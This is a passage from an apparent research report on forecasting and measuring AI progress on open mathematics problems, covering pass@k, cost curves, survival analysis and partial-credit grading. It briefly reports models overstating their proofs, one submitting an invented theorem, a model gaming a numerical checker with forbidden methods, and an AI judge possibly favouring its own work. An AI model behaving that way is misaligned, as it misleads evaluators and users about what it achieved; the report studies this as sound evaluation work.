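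They did not claim that every jump was an artefact, and later work found some jumps that still appear when the metric is changed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared them by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On four of twelve datasets, including university-level exam questions and school mathematics, models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the two exam datasets, the researchers also measured the probability that a model gave to the correct option, and this graded score began to rise at a similar loss.

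*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports another kind of jump, in which models trained the same way from different random starting points fell into separate clusters of good and bad performance, even on a continuous measure of error. A developer that trains one large model may see no intermediate stage. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists other tasks, such as modular arithmetic, that show jumps under continuous metrics, and treats the debate as unsettled.

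This dispute matters less for open problems, because the graded scores in these experiments all depend on knowing the correct answer. Nobody can count the edits between a failed proof and the correct one, or calculate the probability that a model assigns to the correct proof, until somebody has found that proof. Even if some underlying quantity improves smoothly before the first solve, evaluators can't use these scores to track it.

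### Forecasting from below the floor

Forecasters without a graded score can measure very small success rates directly. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) sampled answers to each question until one or two passed, up to about 100,000 samples, and divided the number of passes by the number of samples. This let them detect success rates near one in 100,000.

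They then fitted the curve *P* = exp(−*cN*^−α), where *N* is the number of parameters in the model and *c* and α are constants. In the chain model, *P* is roughly e raised to minus the expected number of errors, so fitting this curve means assuming that the expected number of errors falls as a power of model size. Using models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, they predicted that a 2.4-billion-parameter model would pass 5.987% of a set of programming tasks, and the true figure was 5.990%. Other forecasts were less exact. On a task of naming films from emojis, the method predicted 0.31% and the true figure was 0.26%. On three of eight tasks designed to test learning from unusual examples, the smallest models had no successes after 100,000 samples.

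This method needs cheap attempts and an automatic checker. If each attempt cost $300, the cap Epoch AI used for the Erdős problems, 100,000 attempts at one problem would cost $30 million.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast over a much larger range. OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to predict how often GPT-4 would pass programming tasks from the same collection. It registered the forecasts before training ended, and most of them were accurate. But it left out the 15 hardest tasks and fitted the curve only to tasks that every model in the comparison had solved at least once in many attempts. The small models' success rates were low but measurable, which isn't true of a problem that no system has solved.

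Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, took models that did no better than chance at a task and trained them further on examples of it. This extra training made the ability appear in weaker models. By varying the number of examples, they estimated when the ability would appear without the extra training. On two tasks, their forecasts worked for models trained with up to about four times as much computing power, but on two others the limit was about twice as much. If the computing power a developer uses for training grows fourfold a year, that is about a year's notice on the first two tasks and six months' on the others.

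*Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) forecasts further ahead by making the test easier. The model is shown part of a correct solution, or a stronger model influences its choice of words. Small models that score near zero without help then begin to succeed, and their scores rise smoothly with the amount of help. The paper fits one curve to both model size and amount of help, then extends it to predict how a larger model would score without help. On school and competition mathematics and a set of expert-level questions, the median error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for an ordinary forecast. One forecast came within 3 points of the score of a model trained with a thousand times more computing power than any model used in the fit.

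Their main results leave out cases in which even the largest model scored zero without help, so they don't show how often the method would predict a success that never comes. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that forecasts of task scores have been much noisier and less reliable than forecasts of loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no simple formula fits every task, because some scores rise steadily while others level off or fall as models grow. A neural network trained on past score histories had an average error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic curves.

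Hints are hard to give for open problems because there is no known solution to reveal and no stronger model that can solve the problem. A developer could train a model further on solved problems, but would have to assume that what helps with those also helps with the unsolved one.

### When one idea is missing

A proof may fail because the system lacks one idea, even if every routine step is reliable. The chain formula therefore needs another factor, *h*, the chance that the system finds the idea: *P* = *h* × *q*ᵏ.

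If *h* is one in a thousand, a system with 99% reliability on each of 50 routine steps succeeds 0.06% of the time. Perfect reliability would raise this only to 0.1%. A developer who sees the system steadily improve at algebra, literature search and formal proof could therefore wrongly predict a solve. A solve can also come without much improvement in routine work, because a system that finds the idea may need only a short argument to finish.

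If systems find ideas by trying many combinations of known methods, the chance of finding the idea could rise gradually, and enough attempts would reveal a small but growing success rate. But a system might lack a concept that every successful combination needs, and the chance would then stay at practically zero until a later system acquired that concept. Barak (2023) points out in *Emergent abilities and grokking* that people often can't divide a complex task into simpler, predictable parts before they have solved it.

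Hu and colleagues explain mathematically how a new approach can make a forecast wrong. Suppose a model has two ways of solving a task, and the one that starts out worse improves faster as models grow. Early measurements reflect only the first way, so a forecast based on them is too low once the second overtakes it. A curve based on this explanation fitted the accelerating scores on their unusual-example tasks better than the standard curve did, although they call their test of the explanation superficial.

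The two Erdős problems that Astra solved could help show whether earlier models were improving gradually or missing a key idea. Since Astra solved both again on every retry, its chance of solving them was probably far above its 3% average. The other models had only one attempt at each, which is too few to show whether their chances were slightly lower than Astra's or practically zero. An evaluator could now give increasingly large portions of the solutions as hints to several generations of older models whose training data predates the solutions. If each generation needed a smaller portion than the last, ability on these problems was rising before the first solve. If every generation failed until the hint contained the key idea, there was probably no gradual trend.

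## Repeated attempts and the cost of a solve

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 again on every retry, which nobody could have known from one attempt at each. An evaluator can score each attempt as all-or-nothing and still get a graded measure by recording how often a system solves a problem and how much each solve costs.

### At least one success in *k* attempts

If every attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, called pass@*k*, is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If *p* is 1%, an evaluator needs 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one solve, which would cost about $21,000 at $300 per attempt.

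Nobody knows *p*, so evaluators estimate pass@*k* from *N* attempts, of which *c* succeeded. The standard estimator takes every possible group of *k* attempts from the *N* and counts the share of groups that contain a success:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*N* − *c*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Astra solved problem 1 in two of four attempts. Those attempts form six pairs, only one of which consists of two failures, so the estimator gives a pass@2 of 5/6, or 83%. Putting the observed rate of one half into the first formula gives 75%, but this method is too low on average, whereas the estimator is unbiased.

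If there are no successes, the estimate is zero for every *k*. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that the estimate's usual standard error is then also zero, the same fault that affects error bars on a score of zero. After three failures in a row, *p* could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level.

A more common mistake is to apply the formula to a success rate averaged over many problems, when pass@*k* has to be calculated for each problem first and then averaged. Suppose a system solves 3% of a set on the first attempt. If it had a 3% chance on every problem, it would solve about 95% of the set given 100 attempts at each. If it always solves the same 3% of the problems and never solves the others, it will still solve only 3% after 100 attempts.

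*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) reports enough attempts to show the difference. The system, also called h1, lets a model keep working on a Lean proof until a checker accepts it or the budget runs out. The team used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and made 16 attempts at each of six Erdős statements that another AI system, AlphaProof Nexus, had recently settled. The last column of the table shows the results expected if all six statements had the same chance of success.

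| Attempts per problem | Share solved, estimated from the 16 attempts | Share solved if all six were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 69% |
| 3 | 80% | 97% |
| 6 | 83% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 83% | over 99.9% |

The share stops at five sixths because all 16 attempts at one problem failed. Failures also concentrate on particular problems in easier tests. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very hard problems with known answers in each of two runs, and eight in the two runs combined. If every problem had been equally likely to be solved, the combined total would have been about eleven.

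### Where Astra's solves fell

After the official run, Epoch AI made further attempts at the 68 Erdős conjectures with Astra, often with larger budgets. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that these attempts were not systematic and don't count as a benchmark score. The table includes the official attempts.

| Problem | Solves / attempts | Cost of each solve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 / 4 | $405, $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 / 6 | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 |
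| 126 | 4 / 4 | $154, $194, $247, $249 |
| 548 | 1 / 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 / 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 / 172 | none |

Astra succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or 7.3%. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the 14 solves would have been spread over about 13 problems, but they came from only five. Astra also solved problem 74 in all six attempts, which would have had a probability of about one in seven million. Its chance of success must therefore have differed enormously between problems.

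On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and that its four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. Astra evidently had several ways to solve these problems, so its success didn't depend on one lucky idea.

The 172 failures are weaker evidence than they look because they are spread over 56 problems, with only two to five attempts at each. Even five failures are compatible with a 45% chance of success on each attempt. By 29 October, 17 conjectures on Adamczewski and Bloom's list had a solution. Astra's attempts had left 12 of these unsolved, including at least five of the 56 problems it had failed repeatedly.

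### When a new problem is worth more than a new attempt

The design effect, used earlier for related problems, also applies to repeated attempts at one problem. Here *ρ* is the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same problem. The standard analysis-of-variance estimate of *ρ* from Epoch AI's counts is about 0.74, but this is rough because it depends heavily on five problems and the attempts had different budgets.

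The effective sample size is the number of attempts divided by the design effect. For attempts at one problem, it can never exceed 1/*ρ*. When *ρ* is 0.74, three attempts at one problem give as much information about Astra's average solve rate as 1.2 attempts at different problems. Ten attempts are equivalent to 1.3, and a thousand to less than 1.4. All 192 attempts are equivalent to roughly 70 at different problems. Other uses of language models can have an even higher *ρ*. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten repeated judgements of the same item by one model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

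Milletarì and Kundu derive the limit by splitting the variance of an average score into two parts. With *M* problems and *N* attempts at each, the variance is

(*τ*² + *w*/*N*) / *M*

where *τ*² is the variance of the true success chances between problems and *w* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), the chance variation between attempts at one problem. More attempts reduce only the second part, while more problems reduce both. In their simulated example, with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points.

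If new problems cost nothing, an evaluator who wants a precise average should therefore attempt each problem once. If they cost something, the best number of attempts per problem is √(*w*/*τ*²) times the square root of the ratio of a new problem's cost to an attempt's cost. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) estimates √(*w*/*τ*²) at 0.53 for programming tasks. With a *ρ* of 0.74, it would be about 0.59. Three attempts at each Erdős problem would then be best if adding a problem cost nearly $8,000, or as much as about 26 attempts.

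A conjecture that an AI system can pick from a database and formalise costs far less than that, so one attempt per problem is usually enough for a large collection. Problems that meet Bloom's standard are scarce no matter how much an evaluator pays, so once the evaluator has attempted them all, it can only learn more by repeating attempts.

Repeated attempts also provide information that an average can't. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can do a particular dangerous task needs many attempts at that task. Repeated attempts can also show improvement on a problem after its first solve, for example from one success in three attempts to six in six. Estimating *ρ* requires at least two attempts at some problems.

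Attempts count as repetitions only if they are independent. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) gave conjectures that one model left unresolved to a stronger model, and in the last pass the model also received the previous model's response. That is a sensible way to get solutions, but three such passes don't give an estimate of pass@3.

### What a solve costs

Astra's 14 successful attempts cost an average of $326 each. All attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, which is over $15,700 per successful attempt and over $44,000 per solved problem. About 2% of the money went to successful attempts.

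Published costs often leave out failed attempts. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi pointed out that a $2,000 figure for the results OpenAI announced in August 2026 did not include any failed attempts.

On easier problems, too, the cost of a successful attempt differs from the cost per solve, which includes failed attempts. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, with a limit of $50 per attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 147 attempts, which cost about $10 each. If all its failed attempts reached the limit, the cost per solve was about $127.

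A single average also doesn't show how the solve rate depends on the budget. Adamczewski recorded the cost at which each successful attempt reached a solution, and plotted the share of conjectures solved against spending. The share rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending, with no clear plateau up to $200 per attempt.

On a curve with this slope, a new model that scores five points higher at every budget can also match the old model's score for about a third of the money. A cost curve can show improvement that a test with one fixed budget would miss. It can also give some warning of capabilities before they become cheap, because a developer that spends $2,000 per problem today may see solves that most users won't be able to afford until prices fall or models improve.

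Evaluators with a large budget also have to choose between fewer long attempts and more short ones. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) gives a way to compare them. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a budget of *B* buys *B*/*c* attempts, and the chance that they all fail is (1 − *p*)^(*B*/*c*). The option with the larger −ln(1 − *p*)/*c* is therefore more likely to produce at least one success. For example, $3,000 buys ten $300 attempts with a 30% chance each, or thirty $100 attempts with a 10% chance each. The longer attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time, and the shorter ones 96%.

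In that paper's experiments, independent samples were better value than long agent runs, whose costs grew quickly as the model reread more and more text. Moalla and colleagues found the opposite on the five Erdős problems that h1 could solve. Single attempts reached an 82.5% success rate at an average cost of $138, failures included, while groups of three needed $202 to reach at least that rate. This is possibly because h1 regularly condenses its record of earlier work, which keeps long attempts cheaper. At larger budgets, however, repeated attempts achieved the higher success rates.

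### Attempts that the budget stops

An attempt that stops at $300 without a proof shows only that it would have needed more than $300 to succeed, if it could have succeeded at all. Leaving such attempts out of a cost estimate makes problems look cheaper to solve than they are, and recording them as solves at $300 would be false.

Survival analysis deals with this kind of data. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, so only a minimum survival time is known for them. Statisticians call these records right-censored. The measured quantity doesn't have to be time. *Budget-constrained Active Learning to Effectively De-censor Survival Data* (2025) points out that a price known only as a lower bound is censored in the same way, and *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) treats model answers cut off by a length limit as censored. Lean simplifies the analysis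 because it rejects wrong proofs and an attempt can continue until it succeeds or something stops it.

The usual tool is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. At each spend where a solve occurs, it estimates the chance of a solve by dividing the number of solves by the number of attempts still running. It then subtracts each of these chances from one and multiplies the results to estimate the chance that an attempt has not solved the problem by a given spend.

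Suppose a model makes one attempt at each of ten problems. The evaluator can't afford a $300 limit for every problem, so they pick three at random beforehand and lower the limit to $100 for each of those.

| Spend | Attempts still running | What happens | Estimated share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 10 | 1 solve | 10% |
| $80 | 9 | 1 solve | 20% |
| $100 | 8 | 3 reach their limit | 20% |
| $150 | 5 | 1 solve | 36% |
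| $240 | 4 | 1 solve | 52% |
| $300 | 3 | 3 reach their limit | 52% |

At $150, one of the five attempts still running succeeds, so the unsolved share falls from 80% to 80% × 4/5 = 64%. At $240 it falls to 48%. The half-solved budget, at which the model has solved an estimated half of the set, is therefore $240. Simply counting solves gives four in ten, less than half, because the three attempts that stopped at $100 are counted as if they had failed at $300.

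Six months later, a new model solves six of ten problems, at $15, $25, $40, $70, $110 and $280. The other four attempts stop without a solution, two at $100 and two at $300. By the same calculation, the budget needed to solve half the problems has fallen to $110. With only ten problems, the standard error of the first model's 52% is about 19 percentage points, so this is weak evidence of progress.

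In Moalla and colleagues' results on 100 conjectures with known solutions, the cost of a solve fell from one model to a later one. To solve 66 of the conjectures, h1 needed a spending limit of $25 per problem with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but less than $9 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released about five months later. Sol's output tokens cost at least 1.6 times as much as Gemini's, so it must have needed much less billed computation.

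No model has yet solved half of the 492 integer-sequence conjectures. The best one solved 44% of a random subset at $200 per attempt. If each tenfold increase in spending continued to add ten percentage points, it would reach half at about $800 per attempt, but nobody has tested this.

### When the cost curve misleads

A cost in dollars depends on what companies charge, so if a company halves its prices, the half-solved budget also falls by half without any change in ability. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, h1 solved half of the same 100 conjectures at a limit of less than about $0.30 per problem. Much of that low figure reflects the price of the tokens, since DeepSeek's output tokens cost $0.28 per million and GPT-5.6 Sol's cost $30.

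Evaluators can avoid the second problem by keeping token counts and recalculating old results at fixed prices. Comparing different models is harder, because a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. Moalla and colleagues would prefer to compare computation directly, but companies rarely publish enough information to do that.

Another difficulty is that a model may plan its work around its budget. Adamczewski's curves estimate what a model would solve with a $20 limit from attempts with a stated limit of $50 or $200. With $20 it might have tried a quick approach first, so the true curve could be higher at low budgets. Astra's costs have the same flaw because its budget tool under-reported spending. Moalla and colleagues instead told models that computation was effectively unlimited, which gives a model no reason to pace itself, though a real user with $20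 may want it to.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate also assumes that the reason an attempt was stopped is unrelated to whether it would have succeeded. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) argues that a limit fixed in advance meets this condition, but that a crash caused by the model's own malformed output does not. Stopping attempts because they look hopeless also violates the assumption and makes the estimated share solved too high. Moalla and colleagues ended some runs when further spending seemed unreasonable, so a survival analysis of those runs would need to allow for possible bias.

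Some problems may be out of reach at any budget. With Claude Opus 4.7, h1 failed 11 times to prove a known theorem in group theory, spending $6,000 and 255 hours. It proved the theorem when Moalla and colleagues switched to GPT-5.6 Sol. Extrapolating the older model's costs would not have predicted when h1 would succeed. On Erdős problem 125, all 16 of h1's attempts failed because Lean repeatedly ran out of time. AlphaProof Nexus solved that problem in half of its attempts with the same model, so the obstacle was h1's software.

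When a model solves less than half of a set, evaluators can instead use the restricted mean, which is the average spend per problem up to a fixed limit. In the invented example, with a limit of $300, it falls from $217 for the first model to $164 for the second. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same statistic for the number of steps before an agent ends a task. The restricted mean always has a value, but it also has a floor effect. It is $298 for Astra's official run on the 68 Erdős conjectures and exactly $300 for a model that solved none of them, however close its failed attempts came to a proof.

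## Credit for partial progress

An evaluator can also grade failed attempts by how far they got. The grades are an early warning of full solutions only if models with higher grades go on to solve more problems.

### What an ordered scale adds

The invented institute's ten famous problems all went unsolved in its first three years. Suppose a mathematician grades the failed attempts from years one and three as no progress, trivial, nontrivial or breakthrough.

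| Grade in year one | Grade in year three | Number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| No progress | No progress | 1 |
| No progress | Trivial | 2 |
| No progress | Nontrivial | 3 |
| Trivial | Nontrivial | 1 |
| Trivial | Breakthrough | 2 |
| Nontrivial | Trivial | 1 |

On a pass/fail test, all ten problems count as failures in both years. On the ordered scale, eight moved up, one moved down and one did not change. If the systems hadn't improved, each of the nine changes would have been equally likely to be up or down. The chance of at least eight going in the same direction would then be 2 × (9 + 1)/2⁹, or 3.9%, which is below the usual 5% cutoff. This calculation, called a sign test, uses only the order of the grades, so nobody has to decide how much more a breakthrough is worth than a trivial result.

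The gain also has a general formula. In the Rasch model, a pass/fail problem gives *p*(1 − *p*) units of information about ability. For an ordered scale, the corresponding amount is

(1 − Σ*p*ₖ³) / 3

where *p*ₖ is the share of attempts that end at level *k*. With only two levels, this equals *p*(1 − *p*). With very many levels it approaches 1/3, which is only a third more than the 0.25 from a pass/fail problem that a model has an even chance of solving. A scale therefore helps most when solves are rare.

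The formula assumes that a single ability governs every level, so that an improvement multiplies the odds of passing each level by the same factor. If starting a proof and finishing it take different abilities, most of the extra information from partial credit is about the ability to start.

### Grades for 82 open problems

*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects 82 unresolved problems from the research literature, 46 in mathematics and 36 in physics. The oldest is Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, and the newest comes from work first posted in 2025. Seven AI models each submitted one answer per problem after up to 12 hours of work without internet access.

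Four AI models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max) then judged all 574 submissions independently, which made 2,296 reviews. They had no reference solutions. A submission that established everything the problem asked for counted as solved. For partial results, the judges used three levels:

- *Trivial* means a direct application of standard methods, or an easy special case.
- *Nontrivial* means a meaningful family of cases, a better bound, or a reduction that removes part of the difficulty.
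- *Breakthrough* means a result that overcomes a central obstacle and substantially changes the work that remains.

The table gives each model's average over the four judges. The last column adds up the other three.

| Model | Solved | Breakthrough | Nontrivial | Nontrivial or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.0% | 2.1% | 68.3% | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.0% | 2.4% | 53.7% | 63.1% |
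| Qwen3.8-Max | 6.7% | 4.3% | 62.5% | 73.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 61.9% | 74.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 5.5% | 3.0% | 54.3% | 62.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 3.7% | 4.0% | 56.1% | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.4% | 0.9% | 25.0% | 28.4% |

By the formula above, grades give ten times as much information as solves about DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which solved almost nothing, and only 1.9 times as much about Astra. But the high figures in the last column come mostly from the "nontrivial" grade. The judges gave the "breakthrough" grade in only 75 reviews, about 3% of the total.

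Partial credit also changes the ranking of the models. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks second by solves but fifth in the last column, behind Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3-Flash. GLM-5.3 has more solves than the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash but scores slightly lower when partial results count.

Both reversals depend on a single judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, which accepted seven of its own submissions as solved, compared with three of Kimi K3's and two of Qwen3.8-Max's. Without its verdicts, GPT-5.6 Sol drops to fifth by solves as well, and the other three judges all put GLM-5.3 ahead of the Flash version in the last column. GPT-5.6 Sol may favour its own work, or it may be better than the other judges at telling sound proofs from faulty ones. Li and colleagues had no human experts check the verdicts, so their data can't show which explanation is right.

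Partial credit can also rise while the number of solved problems stays the same. When Li and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-Max access to the web, it still solved five problems, but its nontrivial and breakthrough results rose from 59 to 68. An evaluator who didn't know about the web access could have mistaken this for an improvement in the model.

### When the judges disagree

The four judges counted 15, 13, 9 and 9 solves among the same 82 submissions from Astra. They agreed on only eight solves. Some but not all of the judges accepted another seven, and GPT-5.6 Sol accepted all fifteen.

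The judges disagreed even more about partial results. Kimi K3, judging its own submissions, rated 49 of them nontrivial or better, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave that rating to 74. An evaluator who changed judges between two tests could therefore see an unchanged model's score rise from 60% to 90%. To keep scores comparable over time, the evaluator would have to save the old submissions and have the new judge regrade them.

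Models also overstate their results, which makes grading harder. Li and colleagues asked the judges to flag submissions whose arguments did not support everything claimed. Typical cases were treating a conditional result as unconditional, extending a finite check to infinitely many cases, and leaving exceptional cases out of a supposedly complete classification. Individual judges flagged between 0% and 10% of Astra's submissions and between 30% and 93% of GLM-5.3-Flash's. A model's own account of its progress is therefore a poor basis for a grade, though a careless judge may accept it.

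More specific instructions may reduce the disagreement. *PACE* (2026) grades attempts at research problems from 0 to 7, with a separate scheme for each problem. The scheme describes what counts as partial progress, and its drafters write it without first looking at the candidate proofs, so they can't tailor it to what a model achieved. The levels also have to be narrow enough to show progress. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), "partial" covers both a meaningful step towards a proof and a proof with one gap that isn't central, so a system could go from the first to the second without its grade changing.

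### Progress measured by a number

For some problems, a program can measure progress without a judge. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) introduced HorizonMath, which now has 113 problems. Ten have known solutions and are used for calibration. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, solved seven of those ten and six of the other 103.

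One of those six problems is to arrange 128 thin triangles, each with a fixed slope, so that they overlap to cover the smallest possible area. An early construction covered an area of 0.1192. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve reduced this to 0.1148, and GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 0.1091, a further reduction of 4.93%.

HorizonMath counts any improvement on the record as a pass and ranks the passes by the size of the improvement. Under this report's stricter definition of a solve, the triangle result is partial progress, because nobody knows the smallest possible area. Another of the six results improves a bound in Ramsey theory and also leaves its problem open. The other four are exact formulas that match a numerical value to high precision, which is strong evidence that the formulas are correct but not proof.

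The program can calculate the area of any valid arrangement, even one that doesn't beat the record. If successive models reached areas of 0.130, 0.120 and 0.115, none would beat the record, but an evaluator could see them approaching it. The program's results would also be comparable from year to year, unlike those of a changing panel of judges.

These numbers are an imperfect warning sign. A 5% smaller area and a 5% better Ramsey bound may take very different amounts of insight, so averaging percentages across problems makes little sense. More computing time can also improve a construction without any new idea. GPT-5.4 Pro's entry was a program that searched for better positions. Models can also exploit a purely numerical check. One version of GPT-5.6 Sol submitted 50 answers that had the right value but used forbidden methods, such as numerical root-finding in place of a formula.

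Many problems have no such number. In *AI Discovery in Combinatorics*, Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues (2026) present 29 open problems in which the task is to find a simple rule that explains a family of polynomials. In their view, a rule that fits the data only approximately is wrong, so there is no partial result to credit. Astra had two hours per problem and produced no accepted solution. OpenAI's unreleased models proposed solutions to 21 of the problems, and Cainelli and colleagues consider ten of these genuine. They hadn't expected notable results from the collaboration. The comparison doesn't isolate the models' ability, because OpenAI also used its own software, but Astra's score gave no indication that OpenAI's models would get these results.

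Formal checking has a different gap. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their test gives no credit for relating a conjecture to a famous open problem. If a model showed that an Erdős conjecture implies the Collatz conjecture, mathematicians might well regard that as the final result on the Erdős conjecture for now, but the model would score zero. Lean could check the implication but couldn't decide that it deserves credit, so somebody would have to write down the valuable intermediate results in advance.

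When people formalise parts and variants of a problem, the count of solved statements can overstate how many problems were solved. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier system that settled nine of 353 formal statements about Erdős problems. These came from seven problems, of which the system had unambiguously solved only four. Two others remained open, because the system had settled two of the three parts of one and only a variant of the other.

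### Grades from expert referees

Mathematicians can recognise progress that no program can measure. In the First Proof project, they test AI systems on problems from their own research that they have solved but not yet published. The problems aren't strictly open, but the systems have no published solution to copy. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four systems on ten such problems. Thirty expert referees read the 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each, without knowing which system had written them.

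An editorial board then graded each proof as a journal would, rating it essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. An error counted as minor if the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it and would not need to check the correction. Seven of the ten problems had at least one submission with a passing grade, meaning flawless or minor revisions. Two more had a submission that needed major revisions.

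The board passed 17 of the 39 submissions, asked for major revisions on three and rejected 19, so for most failures the four-level scale gave no more information than a pass/fail verdict. A journal's scale measures whether a proof can be repaired, so an honest partial result may get no credit. On a geometry problem, one system went beyond the existing literature and stated clearly that it had not proved the main result. The board rejected its submission, along with one containing an invented theorem that was equivalent to the problem and attributed to the problem's author.

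Experts don't always agree either. The referees debated whether to reject one submission or ask for major revisions, because its proof relied on a claim that was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that some answers were borderline, which left the final scores slightly uncertain. To build a test for AI proof checkers, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) dropped one error-prone system and kept only the proofs on which the referees agreed, which left 16 of the original 39.

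First Proof's third round, in October 2026, used a correctness score from −1 to 1. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a wrong proof could score below zero, while a blank page and a partial result acknowledged as partial both scored zero. This discourages overclaiming, but it gives no credit to a system that progresses from blank pages to real partial results. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that the five systems had 9, 7, 4, 3 and 0 correct solutions out of ten. The problems and the scoring had changed since the second round, so the two sets of results don't form a trend.

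### Does partial progress predict solves?

The best test would be to grade failed attempts and then see which of the problems later systems solve. Nobody seems to have published such a test, but two comparisons give some indication.

Li and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-Max on their 82 problems with two agent programs, OpenCode and Claude Code, and had GLM-5.3 grade both runs. The Claude Code run left 77 problems unsolved, but GLM-5.3 judged that it had made a breakthrough on four of them. The OpenCode run solved three of those four and none of the other 73. If the grades were unrelated to solves, the chance of this would be about 1 in 18,000. The OpenCode run left 75 problems unsolved, with a breakthrough on six. The Claude Code run solved one of those six and none of the other 69.

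A breakthrough therefore seems close to a solve. But both runs used the same model, so they show what a second attempt might achieve rather than how a later model will perform. The single judge may also have graded two similar, nearly complete arguments differently. And no problem with a nontrivial result in one run was solved in the other, although nontrivial results account for most of the partial credit in the benchmark.

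First Proof's second round suggests the opposite, but on much less data. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own failed five of the ten problems, with four rejections and one submission that needed major revisions. ProofCouncil, a system built mainly on the same model, spent more than 25 times as much and passed two of the four problems on which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had been rejected. It also needed major revisions on the problem where ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had needed them. This could easily be chance. If the grades did not predict which of the five problems ProofCouncil would pass, both passes would still be among those four 60% of the time.

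During First Proof's first round in February 2026, OpenAI tried the ten problems on a model that was still in training. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the model could already solve two of them and, by the company's estimate, solved at least three more as training continued. The post gives no grades for the earlier failures, which could have shown whether the model was getting closer on those three before it solved them. Outside grading matters too, because OpenAI first thought that its proof of another problem was probably correct and later concluded that it was wrong.

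Epoch AI's Erdős test could provide a better answer. Graders who hadn't seen any solutions could assess Astra's attempts on the 63 conjectures it never solved, 12 of which others had solved by 29 October. If the attempts on those 12 got clearly higher grades than the attempts on the other 51, partial progress would have predicted which problems would soon be solved.

### When the last step is the hard one

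A mathematician may object that a proof with one step missing can be no closer to complete than no proof at all, because the missing step may be the only hard one. AI systems often produce proofs of this kind. Abouzaid and colleagues report that submissions tended to treat routine parts in meticulous detail and gloss over the hardest steps, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments". A grader who gives credit for the amount of correct work would reward such proofs.

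Reducing a problem to a simpler-looking claim doesn't always help either. In First Proof's second round, a submission on a probability problem relied on a lemma wrongly presented as known. The referees noted that even a slightly weaker version of the lemma would imply an open conjecture. That conjecture is probably at least as hard as an almost 40-year-old one that mathematicians have only partly resolved. The remaining step was harder than the original problem, even though the argument looked nearly complete.

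One of Li and colleagues' physics problems shows that one model can solve a problem even when no other model comes close. The task was to determine whether the error in Linus Pauling's formula for counting certain arrangements on a network vanishes as each point gains more connections, however large the network is. Qwen3.8-Max proved that it does, but only for networks that were not too large, and Kimi K3 reduced one family of cases to an estimate it couldn't prove. In the Qwen judge's reviews, no model except Astra got beyond a nontrivial result. Astra found a bound that didn't depend on the network's size, and all four judges accepted its solution.

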